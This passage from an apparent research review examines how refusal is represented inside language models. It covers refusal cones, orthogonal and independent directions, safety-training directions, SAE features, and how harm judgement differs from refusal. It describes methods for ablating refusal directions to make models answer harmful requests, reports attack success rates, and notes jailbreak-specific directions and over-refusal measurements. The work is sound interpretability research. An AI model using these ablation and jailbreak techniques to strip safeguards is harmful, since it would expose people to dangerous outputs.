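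The figure of "up to five dimensions" therefore depends partly on how well a cone's directions must work for it to count as a concept cone. Under the strict definition, a cone in which many directions barely work does not count.

A cone is also less clear evidence about the model's workings than it seems. Suppose a harmful request produces an activation with a component of 3 along b₁ and 4 along b₂, harmless requests have components of 0 along both, and the model refuses whenever the two components add up to more than 5. The harmful request's total is 7, so the model refuses it. Ablating b₁ leaves a total of 4, ablating b₂ leaves 3, and ablating any direction between them leaves 4 or less, so each of these ablations stops the refusal. Adding six units of any of these directions to a harmless request brings its total to at least 6, so the model refuses. Ablating any of them has no effect on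 harmless requests.

This toy model has a perfect two-dimensional refusal cone, but it makes only one decision, by comparing a single number to a threshold. The cone exists because there are many ways to push that number below the threshold.

There is some evidence that real models are more complicated than this. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers drew several directions from a four-dimensional cone and counted only the most effective one for each request. This removed more refusals than using a single direction for the same number of attempts with randomly varied wording, although the advantage vanished as the number of attempts grew. Different directions seem to matter more for different requests. That would also happen in the toy model if the shares of the total from b₁ and b₂ varied between requests.

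Cones, too, are found outside safety. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to simple factual statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and looked for directions whose removal makes a model deny a true statement. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablation reversed every answer with cones of one to five dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, it did so with one or two dimensions but reversed only 27.1% of answers with five. If factual judgments can also have a five-dimensional cone, finding one for refusal tells us little about refusal in particular.

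### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

The edges of a cone are at right angles, and it is natural to assume that directions at right angles have nothing to do with each other. At the moment of ablation this is correct. If r · v = 0, removing v from an activation x leaves its component along r unchanged:

r · (x − (v · x) v) = r · x − (v · x)(r · v) = r · x

But the next layer takes the altered activation as input, and its output may depend on the missing component. Suppose x has a component of 2 along v and 1 along r, and a later layer adds three times the component along v to the component along r. Normally the component along r rises to 1 + 6 = 7. If an experimenter ablates v before that layer, the layer adds nothing and the component along r stays at 1. Ablating v therefore removes most of the later component along r, even though the two directions are at right angles.

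Wollschläger and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 2B, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. So they proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions r and v meet it if, at every layer,

cos(x, r) is the same with and without ablation of v, and
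cos(x, v) is the same with and without ablation of r

where cos(x, r) is the component of x along r divided by the length of x. Because the condition covers every layer, it rules out indirect effects like the one in the example, as well as direct overlap.

They added a penalty for violating this condition and searched for refusal directions that were independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. The method makes directions only approximately independent, but in Gemma 2 2B they came close to meeting the condition. They found several such directions in each model. Ablating any of them removed clearly more refusals than ablating a random direction, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last.

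The independent directions are a problem for the idea that a single switch controls refusal. When the researchers ablated one of them, the difference-in-means direction stayed at nearly its normal strength, yet the model answered some requests it would have refused. A strong component along the original direction is evidently not always enough to produce a refusal. The researchers also showed that input text alone can weaken the first independent direction, so the direction is not limited to activations that no real prompt produces.

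They then ablated several independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Each added direction raised the attack success rate. With four directions, the rate passed that of the single difference-in-means direction, and further directions added less. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement. They conclude that the independent directions correspond to distinct mechanisms.

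The weaker conclusion, that refusal has several distinct *inputs*, seems safer. In the toy model, b₁ and b₂ contribute separately to the total, and ablating b₁ leaves the component along b₂ at 4. In a space with thousands of other dimensions, where losing one component barely changes the activation's length, b₁ and b₂ would pass the test for representational independence even though both feed one decision. If there were more such inputs, and some requests exceeded the threshold by more than others, ablating each further direction would bring more requests below it, which is the pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Having several inputs could also explain why one difference-in-means direction has about the same effect as four independent ones, since an average over many harmful requests would pick up several inputs at once.

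The researchers acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also can't rule out that their method missed other regions of activation space that control refusal.

There is a more general reason not to count mechanisms by counting directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that later layers may be insensitive to many changes in an activation. If J is the matrix that says how small changes in the activation affect the output, and n is a vector with Jn = 0, then

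J(v + n) = Jv

so adding v + n has the same effect as adding v, to a first approximation, even though it points somewhere else. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever J ignores any direction at all.

They tested this on five traits, including politeness and formality, in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the original one made little difference. The average gap in the measured trait was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Vectors from two different extraction methods also had similar effects, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Vectors that point in largely opposite directions should have opposite effects, which suggests that in some cases neither vector had much effect. The traits also did not include refusal, and the experiments added vectors without ablating any. The algebra still applies, however,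 and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar finding for refusal itself. It reports that steering with directions for different refusal types produces a shared trade-off, even though the directions are geometrically distinct.

### Directions that safety training adds

Another way to look for refusal directions is to see what changes when a model learns to refuse. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, gave Llama-3.1 8B extra safety training on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They then compared its activations before and after. For each layer, they found the matrix W and vector b that best predict the new activation from the old one:

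x_after ≈ W x_before + b

If training had no effect, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes what training changed. The researchers used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of this change, as Ponkshe and colleagues did with weight updates.

In the first ten layers, one dominant direction accounted for nearly all of the change produced by the simpler of two training methods. Other directions became important only later, peaking around layer 20. In the later layers, the dominant direction accurately predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it from layer 25 eliminated the retrained model's ability to refuse.

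The smaller directions responded to the style of a request more than to how harmful it was. The researchers traced each direction back to the words that activated it. One direction in layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and it weakened the dominant direction later in the model. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and it strengthened the dominant direction. A third responded when a prompt combined an imaginary scenario with an instruction to begin the answer cheerfully, a pattern typical of one jailbreak technique. When the researchers removed this direction, the model stopped refusing jailbreaks of that type but still refused the others.

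The smaller directions look a lot like several inputs to one decision. Removing them changes what the model refuses, but they seem to work largely by raising or lowering activation along the dominant direction.

The researchers also suppressed most of the smaller directions together, leaving alone the dominant direction and others that strongly tracked harm. Refusals fell, but the activations moved away from those of harmless requests along the dominant direction, the opposite of what one would expect. The intervention may have stopped refusals partly by pushing the activations out of their normal range.

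The smaller directions may also reflect the training data as much as refusal. The data contained several families of jailbreaks, each with its own style, and Pan and colleagues suspect the model learned some of these styles as shortcuts. They expect more varied data to produce more directions. Their method would miss features the model already had, such as recognising toxic content, because these did not have to change during training. Llama-3.1 8B had already learned to refuse plainly harmful requests, so the directions they found mostly capture what it had to learn to refuse disguised ones.

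Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gives a more basic reason why the training data could matter. Refusals in training data tend to begin in the same way, often with "I'm sorry". If every refusal starts with the same word, training pushes the activations for all harmful requests towards that word, and so in much the same direction. Labunets measures the effective number of dimensions with the *stable rank*, which is 1 when all the rows of a matrix are parallel and higher when they point in varied directions. For the matrix of first words in the training refusals, it has a simple form:

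stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first word)

The stable rank is about 1.1 if nine refusals in ten begin with the same word, and 5 if refusals are split equally among five opening words. The model's activations may not match this number exactly, but in experiments on a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks in the training updates and with refusals that were harder to remove by ablating one direction.

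This is a case study of one small model. If its result holds more widely, the number of refusal dimensions depends partly on something as superficial as the wording of the training examples, and a developer could raise that number without changing how entangled refusal is with arithmetic.

### Is one dimension enough?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions an experimenter needs. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably induces and suppresses it, such that including more brings little improvement. For refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, the answer was one. A single direction already suppressed refusal about as well as two, three or five did, and was nearly as good at inducing it. They had only 50 test requests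 per condition, so they could have missed small gains from further dimensions. (Refusals that a model gives because someone told it to refuse everything were another matter, and five dimensions were not enough to control them.)

They also found that different ways of extracting the direction gave different vectors with comparable effects, which agrees with Wollschläger and colleagues. Removing one direction can be enough even though the cone has five dimensions, because those five dimensions are the space from which that direction can be chosen. In the toy model, removing any one direction in a quarter of the plane is enough.

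*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports a conflicting result, that one direction is enough in small Qwen3 models but not in larger ones. In Qwen3 8B, the attack success rate was 20% after ablating one direction, 62% after three and 73% after five. In Qwen3 14B, the corresponding rates were 6%, 17% and 19%. Ablating the difference-in-means direction did no better than the single direction, with success rates of 7% in the 8B model and 6% in the 14B model.

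It is too early to say whether larger models generally spread refusal over more dimensions, in which case the 2024 result might apply only to smaller or older models. Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals from models with 70 billion parameters or more using one direction, and Nguyen and colleagues substantially raised the attack success rate of Qwen3-14B with one. The Qwen3 models in the new study also wrote long chains of thought, which can preserve a refusal despite changes to later activations. The study counted an attack as successful only if the model both agreed to answer and provided harmful information, a stricter test than checking for the absence of a refusal phrase.

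Adding the first additional direction to Qwen3 8B's activations made the model refuse harmless requests, as a refusal direction should. Adding the second made it refuse some of them but soon reduced the output to nonsense. The third and fourth had no meaningful effect, and the fifth had none. Most of these therefore don't qualify as refusal directions. They may carry information that refusal needs without being able to trigger it, or the method may have found directions whose removal disrupts refusal for some other reason.

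### Dimensions and entanglement

There is good evidence for more than one refusal direction, though the exact number is doubtful, so a single direction doesn't fully account for refusal. But separability depends on how much these directions overlap with those that other abilities need, rather than on how many there are.

Whether refusal is separable at the level of activations depends on whether harmless computations use the same directions, not on how many directions refusal uses. Suppose refusal used five directions in a model with a 5,120-dimensional residual stream, and harmless activations had no component along any of them. Ablating all five, or 0.1% of the dimensions, would remove refusal and leave every harmless computation unchanged. But if refusal used only one direction, and the model also used it to mark whether a sentence is negative, ablating it would stop refusals and leave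 the model unable to tell "is" from "is not".

Removing five directions removes everything that removing one of them would, and more, so the risk of removing something useful is higher. How much higher depends on the directions.

An experiment on grammar shows how large the difference can be. *LEACE* (2023) presents a method for erasing a concept from a model's activations so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing them as little as possible. The researchers used it to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer, which takes at most one dimension per part of speech. They then measured how well the model predicted text, using bits per byte, where lower is better.

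| Intervention on LLaMA 7B | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Erase a random subspace of the same dimension | 0.69 |
| Erase parts of speech with LEACE | 1.73 |
| Erase parts of speech with an older method | 3.24 |

Removing a handful of random dimensions did no measurable harm. Removing the same number of dimensions that carry grammar did severe harm, and with the older method the model predicted text worse than a model that uses only token frequencies (2.90). As with the optimised refusal directions, the harm depended on the method. Both methods in the last two rows erase the same concept, but the older one does far more damage, so anyone who had used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

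The refusal studies offer less systematic evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. Pan and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary instructions, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The retrained model scored 6.59. Removing the dominant refusal direction raised this to 7.04, while removing a small direction for one type of jailbreak raised it to 7.32. Suppressing most of the smaller directions together gave 7.23. The increase in perplexity therefore did not track the number of directions or their importance for refusal. However, Pan and colleagues did not test random directions as a control, and they subtracted a set amount of each direction instead of projecting it out, which can itself do damage.

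Wang and colleagues found that ablating three or five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B began to make its output incoherent, and they suggest that the extra dimensions overlap with more general abilities. This is consistent with entanglement, but the extra dimensions also did not improve control over refusals of harmful requests. Removing more dimensions than the behaviour needs can damage a model even if the behaviour is perfectly separable.

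Wollschläger and colleagues reported benchmark scores for single optimised directions but not for whole cones, so their study doesn't show how removing all five dimensions would affect a model's general ability. The Qwen3 results come closer to showing this. Ablating five directions removed most of Qwen3 8B's refusals without much change in its MMLU score. Ablating five directions in Qwen3 14B removed far fewer refusals, yet its MMLU score dropped, and the researchers could not explain why. The random ablations by Nguyen and colleagues showed that MMLU is an insensitive test, so the 8B result doesn't establish that the model used those five directions only for refusal. Still, Qwen3 8B did better than Qwen3 14B at keeping its MMLU score, even though it lost more of its refusals.

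## Comparisons between different kinds of refusal

Most of these experiments studied refusals of harmful requests, but models also refuse requests that leave out essential information, need an ability they lack, or treat them as people. If each kind of refusal has its own mechanism, it might be possible to remove safety refusals without affecting the others.

### Eleven sets of requests

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of requests in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven sets concern topics covered by safety or content policy, such as crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. The other four contain requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities (such as transcribing an audio file) or treat it as human. For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 requests the model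 should decline and 32 it should answer.

In Gemma, directions from different samples of the same set were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities above 0.95. Directions from different sets typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so the differences between sets are not sampling noise. The published similarities average 0.71 among the seven safety sets, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups.

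The sets also differ in subject matter, which alone could have produced different directions. But the researchers labelled every request by subject and found that each set covered many subjects, and that politics and law appeared in all 11.

The source of the requests seems to matter more. In nine of the sets, the requests to decline come from one collection and the requests to answer from another, so their directions also capture any difference in style between the collections. The two safety sets without this problem have average similarities of 0.24 and 0.12 with the four non-safety sets, compared with 0.43 to 0.64 for the other five safety sets. Safety and non-safety refusals may therefore be less alike in activation space than the overall average suggests.

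### Adding a direction and removing one

The researchers then added each direction while Gemma answered 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. The table averages the published results within each group of directions.

| Strength of steering | Safety directions: harmful refused | Safety directions: benign refused | Other directions: harmful refused | Other directions: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
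| Moderate | 98% | 65% | 94% | 39% |
| Strong | 100% | 99% | 97% | 63% |
| Strongest | 100% | 100% | 99% | 93% |

At any given strength, the safety directions caused more refusals than the non-safety directions. But the non-safety directions at strong, which is twice the moderate strength, had almost the same effect as the safety directions at moderate. Both groups therefore give nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing benign ones. The researchers compare this to a single control knob.

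The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. When the researchers added the direction for incomplete requests and asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it did not understand. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. According to a language model used to classify the reasons given, all of Gemma's refusals with this second direction cited its limitations. The pattern was less clear in Llama, where the most common reason with the same direction was safety.

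The researchers ablated one safety direction and tested Gemma on requests it had always refused before. They found a larger difference between kinds of refusal.

| Kind of request | Similarity to the general safety direction | Still refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.73 | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0% |
| Unsafe requests from an over-refusal test | 0.63 | 4% |
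| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% |
| General safety | 1.00 | 11% |
| Safety, from a broader collection | 0.66 | 15% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 34% |
| No definite answer | 0.31 | 45% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 45% |
| Treating the model as human | 0.23 | 45% |

Removing a safety direction stopped nearly all safety refusals and more than half of the non-safety refusals, so the two groups are far from independent, although a third to a half of the non-safety refusals remained. Llama and Qwen also kept refusing many non-safety requests, but the researchers had chosen the test requests using Gemma, so the results for Llama and Qwen have no proper baseline.

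Two directions can be interchangeable when added but not when removed. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the model refuses whenever their sum is more than 5. The safety direction is r = (1, 0) and the direction for incomplete requests is s = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If a harmless request produces (0, 0), adding ten units of r gives (10, 0) and adding ten units of s gives (6, 8). The sums are 10 and 14, so the model refuses in both cases.

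Now suppose that a harmful request produces (10, 0) and an incomplete one produces (6, 8). Ablating r leaves (0, 0) and (0, 8), so the model stops refusing the harmful request but still refuses the incomplete one, because 8 is more than 5. Adding a direction makes the same change for every request, whereas ablating it removes only what the request produced along that direction, and an incomplete request produces much of its signal along another.

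Ablating the direction halfway between r and s would leave (2, −4) and (−2, 4), which total −2 and 2, so both refusals would stop. A direction built from a mixture of requests might therefore suppress refusal more broadly than one built from safety requests alone.

The evidence for this is mixed. On a larger pool of requests that Gemma normally refused, the best type of mixed direction stopped 96% of safety refusals and 35% of non-safety refusals on average. A direction built only from safety requests stopped 96% and 25%, respectively, and another type of mixed direction stopped 57% and 16%. In Qwen, the safety-only direction did better than any mixed direction. A mixed direction can suppress many kinds of refusal at once, but no version stopped most of Gemma's non-safety refusals.

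### Refusing by mistake and refusing for lack of knowledge

One of the 11 sets is named for over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it looks dangerous. But according to the paper's appendix, that set's direction comes from contrasting unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. In a separate analysis, the researchers compared harmless requests that a model refused with harmless requests that it answered. The resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 with the one for harmful requests.

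*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports a similarity of 0.41 in Llama-3.1 8B, using tasks such as translating or judging the sentiment of alarming text. Ablating the direction for harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 65% to 20% (a 69% reduction) and over-refusals from 55% to 25% (a 55% reduction). The paper concludes that over-refusal needs a different intervention for each task, but the difference between the two reductions is not large for a single run on one model. Directions with limited overlap can evidently still share much of their effect.

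Refusals for lack of knowledge look more like safety refusals when researchers match the requests closely. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used 213 groups of four requests. A group might contain a request for the phone number of someone who does not exist, a request for the phone number of a real private person, and an answerable counterpart to each. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79.

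The similarity was 0.71 in the standard Gemma 2 9B, but the 11-set comparison found only 0.30 in the same model between general safety and requests beyond its abilities. The two comparisons don't cover quite the same kinds of refusal, and the 0.71 comes from the layer with the closest match. Still, the gap shows how much these similarities depend on the choice of requests and layer.

On the matched requests, a classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from activations was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. This fits the ablation results, in which removing a safety direction also stopped many non-safety refusals. However, classifiers show only what information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it to refuse.

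The paper proposes that a model decides to refuse before it decides on a reason. The evidence for this order is fairly weak. The signal that distinguishes the two reasons grew sharply in the last layers, but the researchers measured its absolute size, and activations tend to grow as layers add to the residual stream. The classifiers' asymmetry was already present in early layers.

### A shared core of features

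To see what different refusal directions have in common, researchers can break them down with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from simpler parts:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list a, in which most entries are zero, partly because of the function σ. The decoder approximately rebuilds the activation by adding up a fixed direction for each non-zero entry. Researchers call each entry, together with its direction, a feature.

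Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are useful because a single neuron can mix unrelated concepts and a single concept can be spread over many neurons, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) explains. But the model does not necessarily compute with these features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats them as classifiers without known labels and notes that the list of features may be incomplete.

For each of the 11 sets, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* lists the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best distinguish refused from answered requests in Gemma. The original version of the paper reports that between 421 and 591 features, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. If the lists were random, almost certainly no feature would appear in all of them. The researchers conclude that refusal uses a shared core of features, along with more specialised ones for particular topics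 and styles. On this view, adding any refusal direction activates much of the same core, which would explain why the directions have similar effects.

A shared core probably exists, but its size is uncertain. The revised version of the paper puts it at 878 to 893 features, but in the paper's other tables, some pairs of lists have only 731 features in common. These figures conflict because all 11 lists together cannot share more features than any two of them do.

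The lists of 1,000 features may also be too long to isolate the ones that matter for refusal. At one layer, the lists for incomplete requests and the over-refusal test share 849 features, yet the directions for these two sets are almost perpendicular. Either the shared features contribute in very different proportions, or many of the 1,000 have little to do with refusal.

Interventions give better evidence that at least some of the features affect refusal. Adding a direction built from a few of a set's top features made Gemma refuse more, while random features had a much weaker effect.

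It is also unclear what the core represents. A language model labelled the features from the requests that activated them most, and the labels changed depending on which sets of requests it was given. It labelled one shared feature as being about harmful public communications when given all the sets together, but about unsupported media formats when given only requests beyond the model's abilities.

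### Harmful requests and questions about the model itself

If refusal has specialised features as well as shared ones, removing the features specialised for one kind of refusal should stop that kind but not another. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B. They compared harmful requests with self-reference requests, which ask the model to reveal things like its system prompt or safety rules. For each kind of request, they zeroed 250 features that were more active on those requests than on ordinary questions.

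| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Self-reference requests refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Removing random features had no effect. The results show a double dissociation between two kinds of refusal, but they come from only about 20 requests of each kind.

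The model may have two separate refusal mechanisms, or two detectors may feed a single refusal mechanism. Khindkar and Povarova favour separate mechanisms because the two groups of features had their effects at different depths. But removing harm features at a late layer also raised compliance with self-reference requests by 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The strongest harm features in that layer concerned apologies and warnings. A shared refusal mechanism would produce this result, so that explanation seems at least as likely.

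That would also be the opposite of the order found in the matched-request study, where the shared commitment to refuse comes before the specific reason. The two studies used different requests and measures, and neither establishes the order.

### Counting phrases and judging compliance

The fall in self-reference refusals from 100% to 35% depends heavily on how one counts refusals. Khindkar and Povarova obtained these figures by searching the responses for typical refusal phrases. They also used a language model to classify each response as a formal refusal, a deflection that avoided the question without openly refusing, or neither.

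| Requests and features removed | Refusals by phrase | Judge: refusal | Judge: deflection | Judge: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, none removed | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, harm features removed | 55% | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Self-reference, none removed | 100% | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Self-reference, self-reference features removed | 35% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

By the phrase count, removing the self-reference features stopped 65% of refusals, but the judge classified 90% of the responses as still refusing or deflecting. The model had mostly changed how it avoided the question. The phrase count was meant to include deflections, and it did before the ablation, but it evidently missed many of them afterwards.

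The judge also rated how far each response complied, on the scale from 0 to 5. Removing the self-reference features raised compliance by only 0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.55), so there may have been no real effect. Removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.50). The double dissociation is therefore much weaker for compliance than for wording, because only removing the harm features had a clear effect on compliance.

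Compliance is also hard to define for some self-reference requests. One asks for the exact data used in the model's alignment training, which the model presumably couldn't reproduce even if it tried. A judge might therefore find little compliance even after an ablation had removed the tendency to refuse.

Khindkar and Povarova also added the direction for harmful requests to self-reference requests. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it used more of the language of safety refusals. The rate of such expressions rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions. Some of the expressions they counted, such as "I cannot provide", are stock refusal phrases, so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals.

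Phrase counts can be reasonably accurate when nobody has intervened on the model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of 401 responses that three people had all labelled the same way, and a trained classifier agreed on 96.3%. But in *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that their keyword detector caught only 57.5% of refusals, mainly because it missed softer ones. Of the responses it flagged, 97.9% were refusals.

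Counting refusal phrases does not distinguish an intervention that makes refusals softer from one that stops them. The original ablation result does not depend on phrase counts alone, because the safety score that Arditi and colleagues measured also fell sharply.

### Why this does not separate refusal from capability

Even a perfect double dissociation between two kinds of refusal would not show that either is separate from the model's general abilities. Khindkar and Povarova ran no capability benchmarks. They checked that the model did not refuse ordinary questions, but a model can still answer such questions and answer them worse than before.

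The features they removed give some reason to expect such losses. Only three of the 15 strongest harm features had automatic labels directly related to harm. Four were labeled as subjects such as biological procedures and programming, and another four as general patterns of discourse. Removing features like these could weaken the model's answers about biology or code without causing any refusals.

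O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified a refusal feature instead of removing it, and measured the effect on capability. In Phi-3 Mini, scores fell from 68.8% to 58.6% on MMLU and from 82.5% to 70.0% on GSM8K, even though the model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions. They suggest that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general abilities. But amplifying an unrelated feature also reduced performance, so much of the drop may come from holding any feature at an unnaturally high value.

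The number of refusal mechanisms or directions in a model does not show whether refusal is separate from capability. A single direction can control refusal effectively even if the underlying structure is varied, and that variety is not evidence that refusal is entangled with anything else.

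## Experiments that separate recognising harm from refusing

After ablation, a model might answer a harmful request because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm but no longer refuses. Counting refusals can't distinguish these possibilities. The difference matters for functional separability because a model that can't recognise harm has lost an ability it also needs for moderating a forum or warning a user about a scam, while one that still recognises it has lost only the connection between recognising and refusing.

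### From request to refusal

Suppose someone asks a chat model for help hiding business income from the tax authority. To refuse for the right reason, the model has to complete roughly four steps, each relying on abilities it also uses for other tasks.

| Step | What the model has to work out | General abilities involved |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | The person wants to conceal income | Grammar, word meanings, context |
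| Judge whether it is harmful | Concealing income is illegal, unlike claiming a deduction | Knowledge of law, social norms and consequences |
| Decide what to do | Whether to refuse, warn or answer in part | Following instructions, weighing considerations |
| Produce the response | Wording that fits the request | Writing |

Real models may not separate these steps or follow this order. But if refusing depends on judging harm, disrupting the judgement should also change what the model refuses, while disrupting the decision to refuse should leave the judgement intact. We therefore shouldn't expect a full double dissociation, in which each can be disrupted without affecting the other, even if judging and refusing use entirely different processes.

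The 2024 ablation left the writing step working, but it is less clear whether it disrupts the judgement or only the decision.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for representations of harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. Chat templates usually put a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. When the researchers deleted these tokens, chat models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

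Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which makes the signals for harmfulness and refusal hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones they refused. At the last token of the user's message, activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests the model answered still had activations similar to those of harmful requests it refused. At the last token of the chat template, activations grouped by whether the model refused.

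The researchers computed a harm direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' slides. If an activation consists purely of an amount *a* of the harm direction, ablating a refusal direction with cosine similarity *c* to it leaves a component of

a(1 − c²)

along the harm direction, or 99% of the original when c = 0.1. The direct damage to the harm signal should therefore be tiny, though removing one direction can still affect another through later layers.

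Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things. The researchers therefore devised a "reply inversion" test, in which they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The table shows the typical answers.

| Request | No steering | Steering along the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
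|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (harm direction reversed) | No |

The harm direction makes a model apologise and refuse in ordinary conversation, but makes it answer "Certainly" in this experiment. A direction that only made refusal words more likely could not do both. This is good evidence that the harm direction represents something like a judgement of harm.

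### Whether "No" is a refusal

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Given a harmless request, the model answered "No" whether or not it was steered along the refusal direction, and Zhao and colleagues infer that its judgement stayed the same. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, jamies, objected that answering "No" is not declining to answer. If steering mostly produces "No", it has arguably failed to cause a real refusal.

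In the same discussion, the researchers replied that "refusal rate" in this test meant the rate of "No" answers. They suggested that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words that mean refusal. They said that steering has mixed results without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", and that the model sometimes does decline to answer.

For harmful requests, adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally means that it now judged them harmless. The direction more likely pushes the model towards "No" whatever the question, since making harmful requests seem harmless would be a strange effect for a direction that causes refusals. An unchanged "No" on harmless requests is therefore weak evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same, because the push towards "No" could hide a change. Neutral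 labels such as A and B would give a better test. Khindkar and Povarova had a similar problem when removing features changed the wording of refusals much more than it changed compliance.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' other results don't depend on the word "No". Certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong, and fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal. When the researchers used the harm signal in Qwen2 to detect persuasion-based jailbreaks, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Models can evidently carry information about harm without acting on it.

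### Recognising harm or recognising wording

A signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones might still have little to do with harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that use a model's activations to detect harmful requests. They were over 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets used to train them, but accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper concludes that the classifiers had learned superficial patterns.

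In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace computed harm directions at 39 points during the training of Olmo 3 7B. The directions separated harmful from harmless test prompts very well even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. The two kinds of prompt came from different collections, so their vocabulary and form were enough to tell them apart. When they used harmless prompts that kept the structure of the harmful ones, performance at the start fell to near chance.

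The groups that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the user's message could also partly reflect wording, since harmful requests that a model answers may share vocabulary with those it refuses. Their steering results are harder to explain by wording, because steering changed the model's answer to the same text.

### What refusal depends on in different models

Reblitz-Richardson compared the information a model uses when it refuses with the information it uses for moral judgement. The main experiment used OLMo-3 7B and matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activations from one request into the model's processing of the other, then measured how far the refusal signal moved.

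Certain moral directions distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. Copying only the part along these directions showed how much they contributed. The table gives the effect as a share of the effect of copying everything.

| Moral directions included | Effect on the refusal signal | Effect on the moral-judgement signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

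Adding more moral directions kept moving the judgement signal, but those after the third had no further effect on the refusal signal. A single harm direction moved the refusal signal by 33%, more than all 16 moral directions combined. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 uses a narrow harm signal and does not use most of the model's moral knowledge.

The evidence for a contrast with moral judgement is only suggestive. The refusal results come from 42 pairs of requests, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference between the two signals runs from −7 to 39 percentage points. The harm direction also explains only about a third of the refusal effect. These results describe changes in a signal inside the model rather than actual refusals, and in a related test the model refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests.

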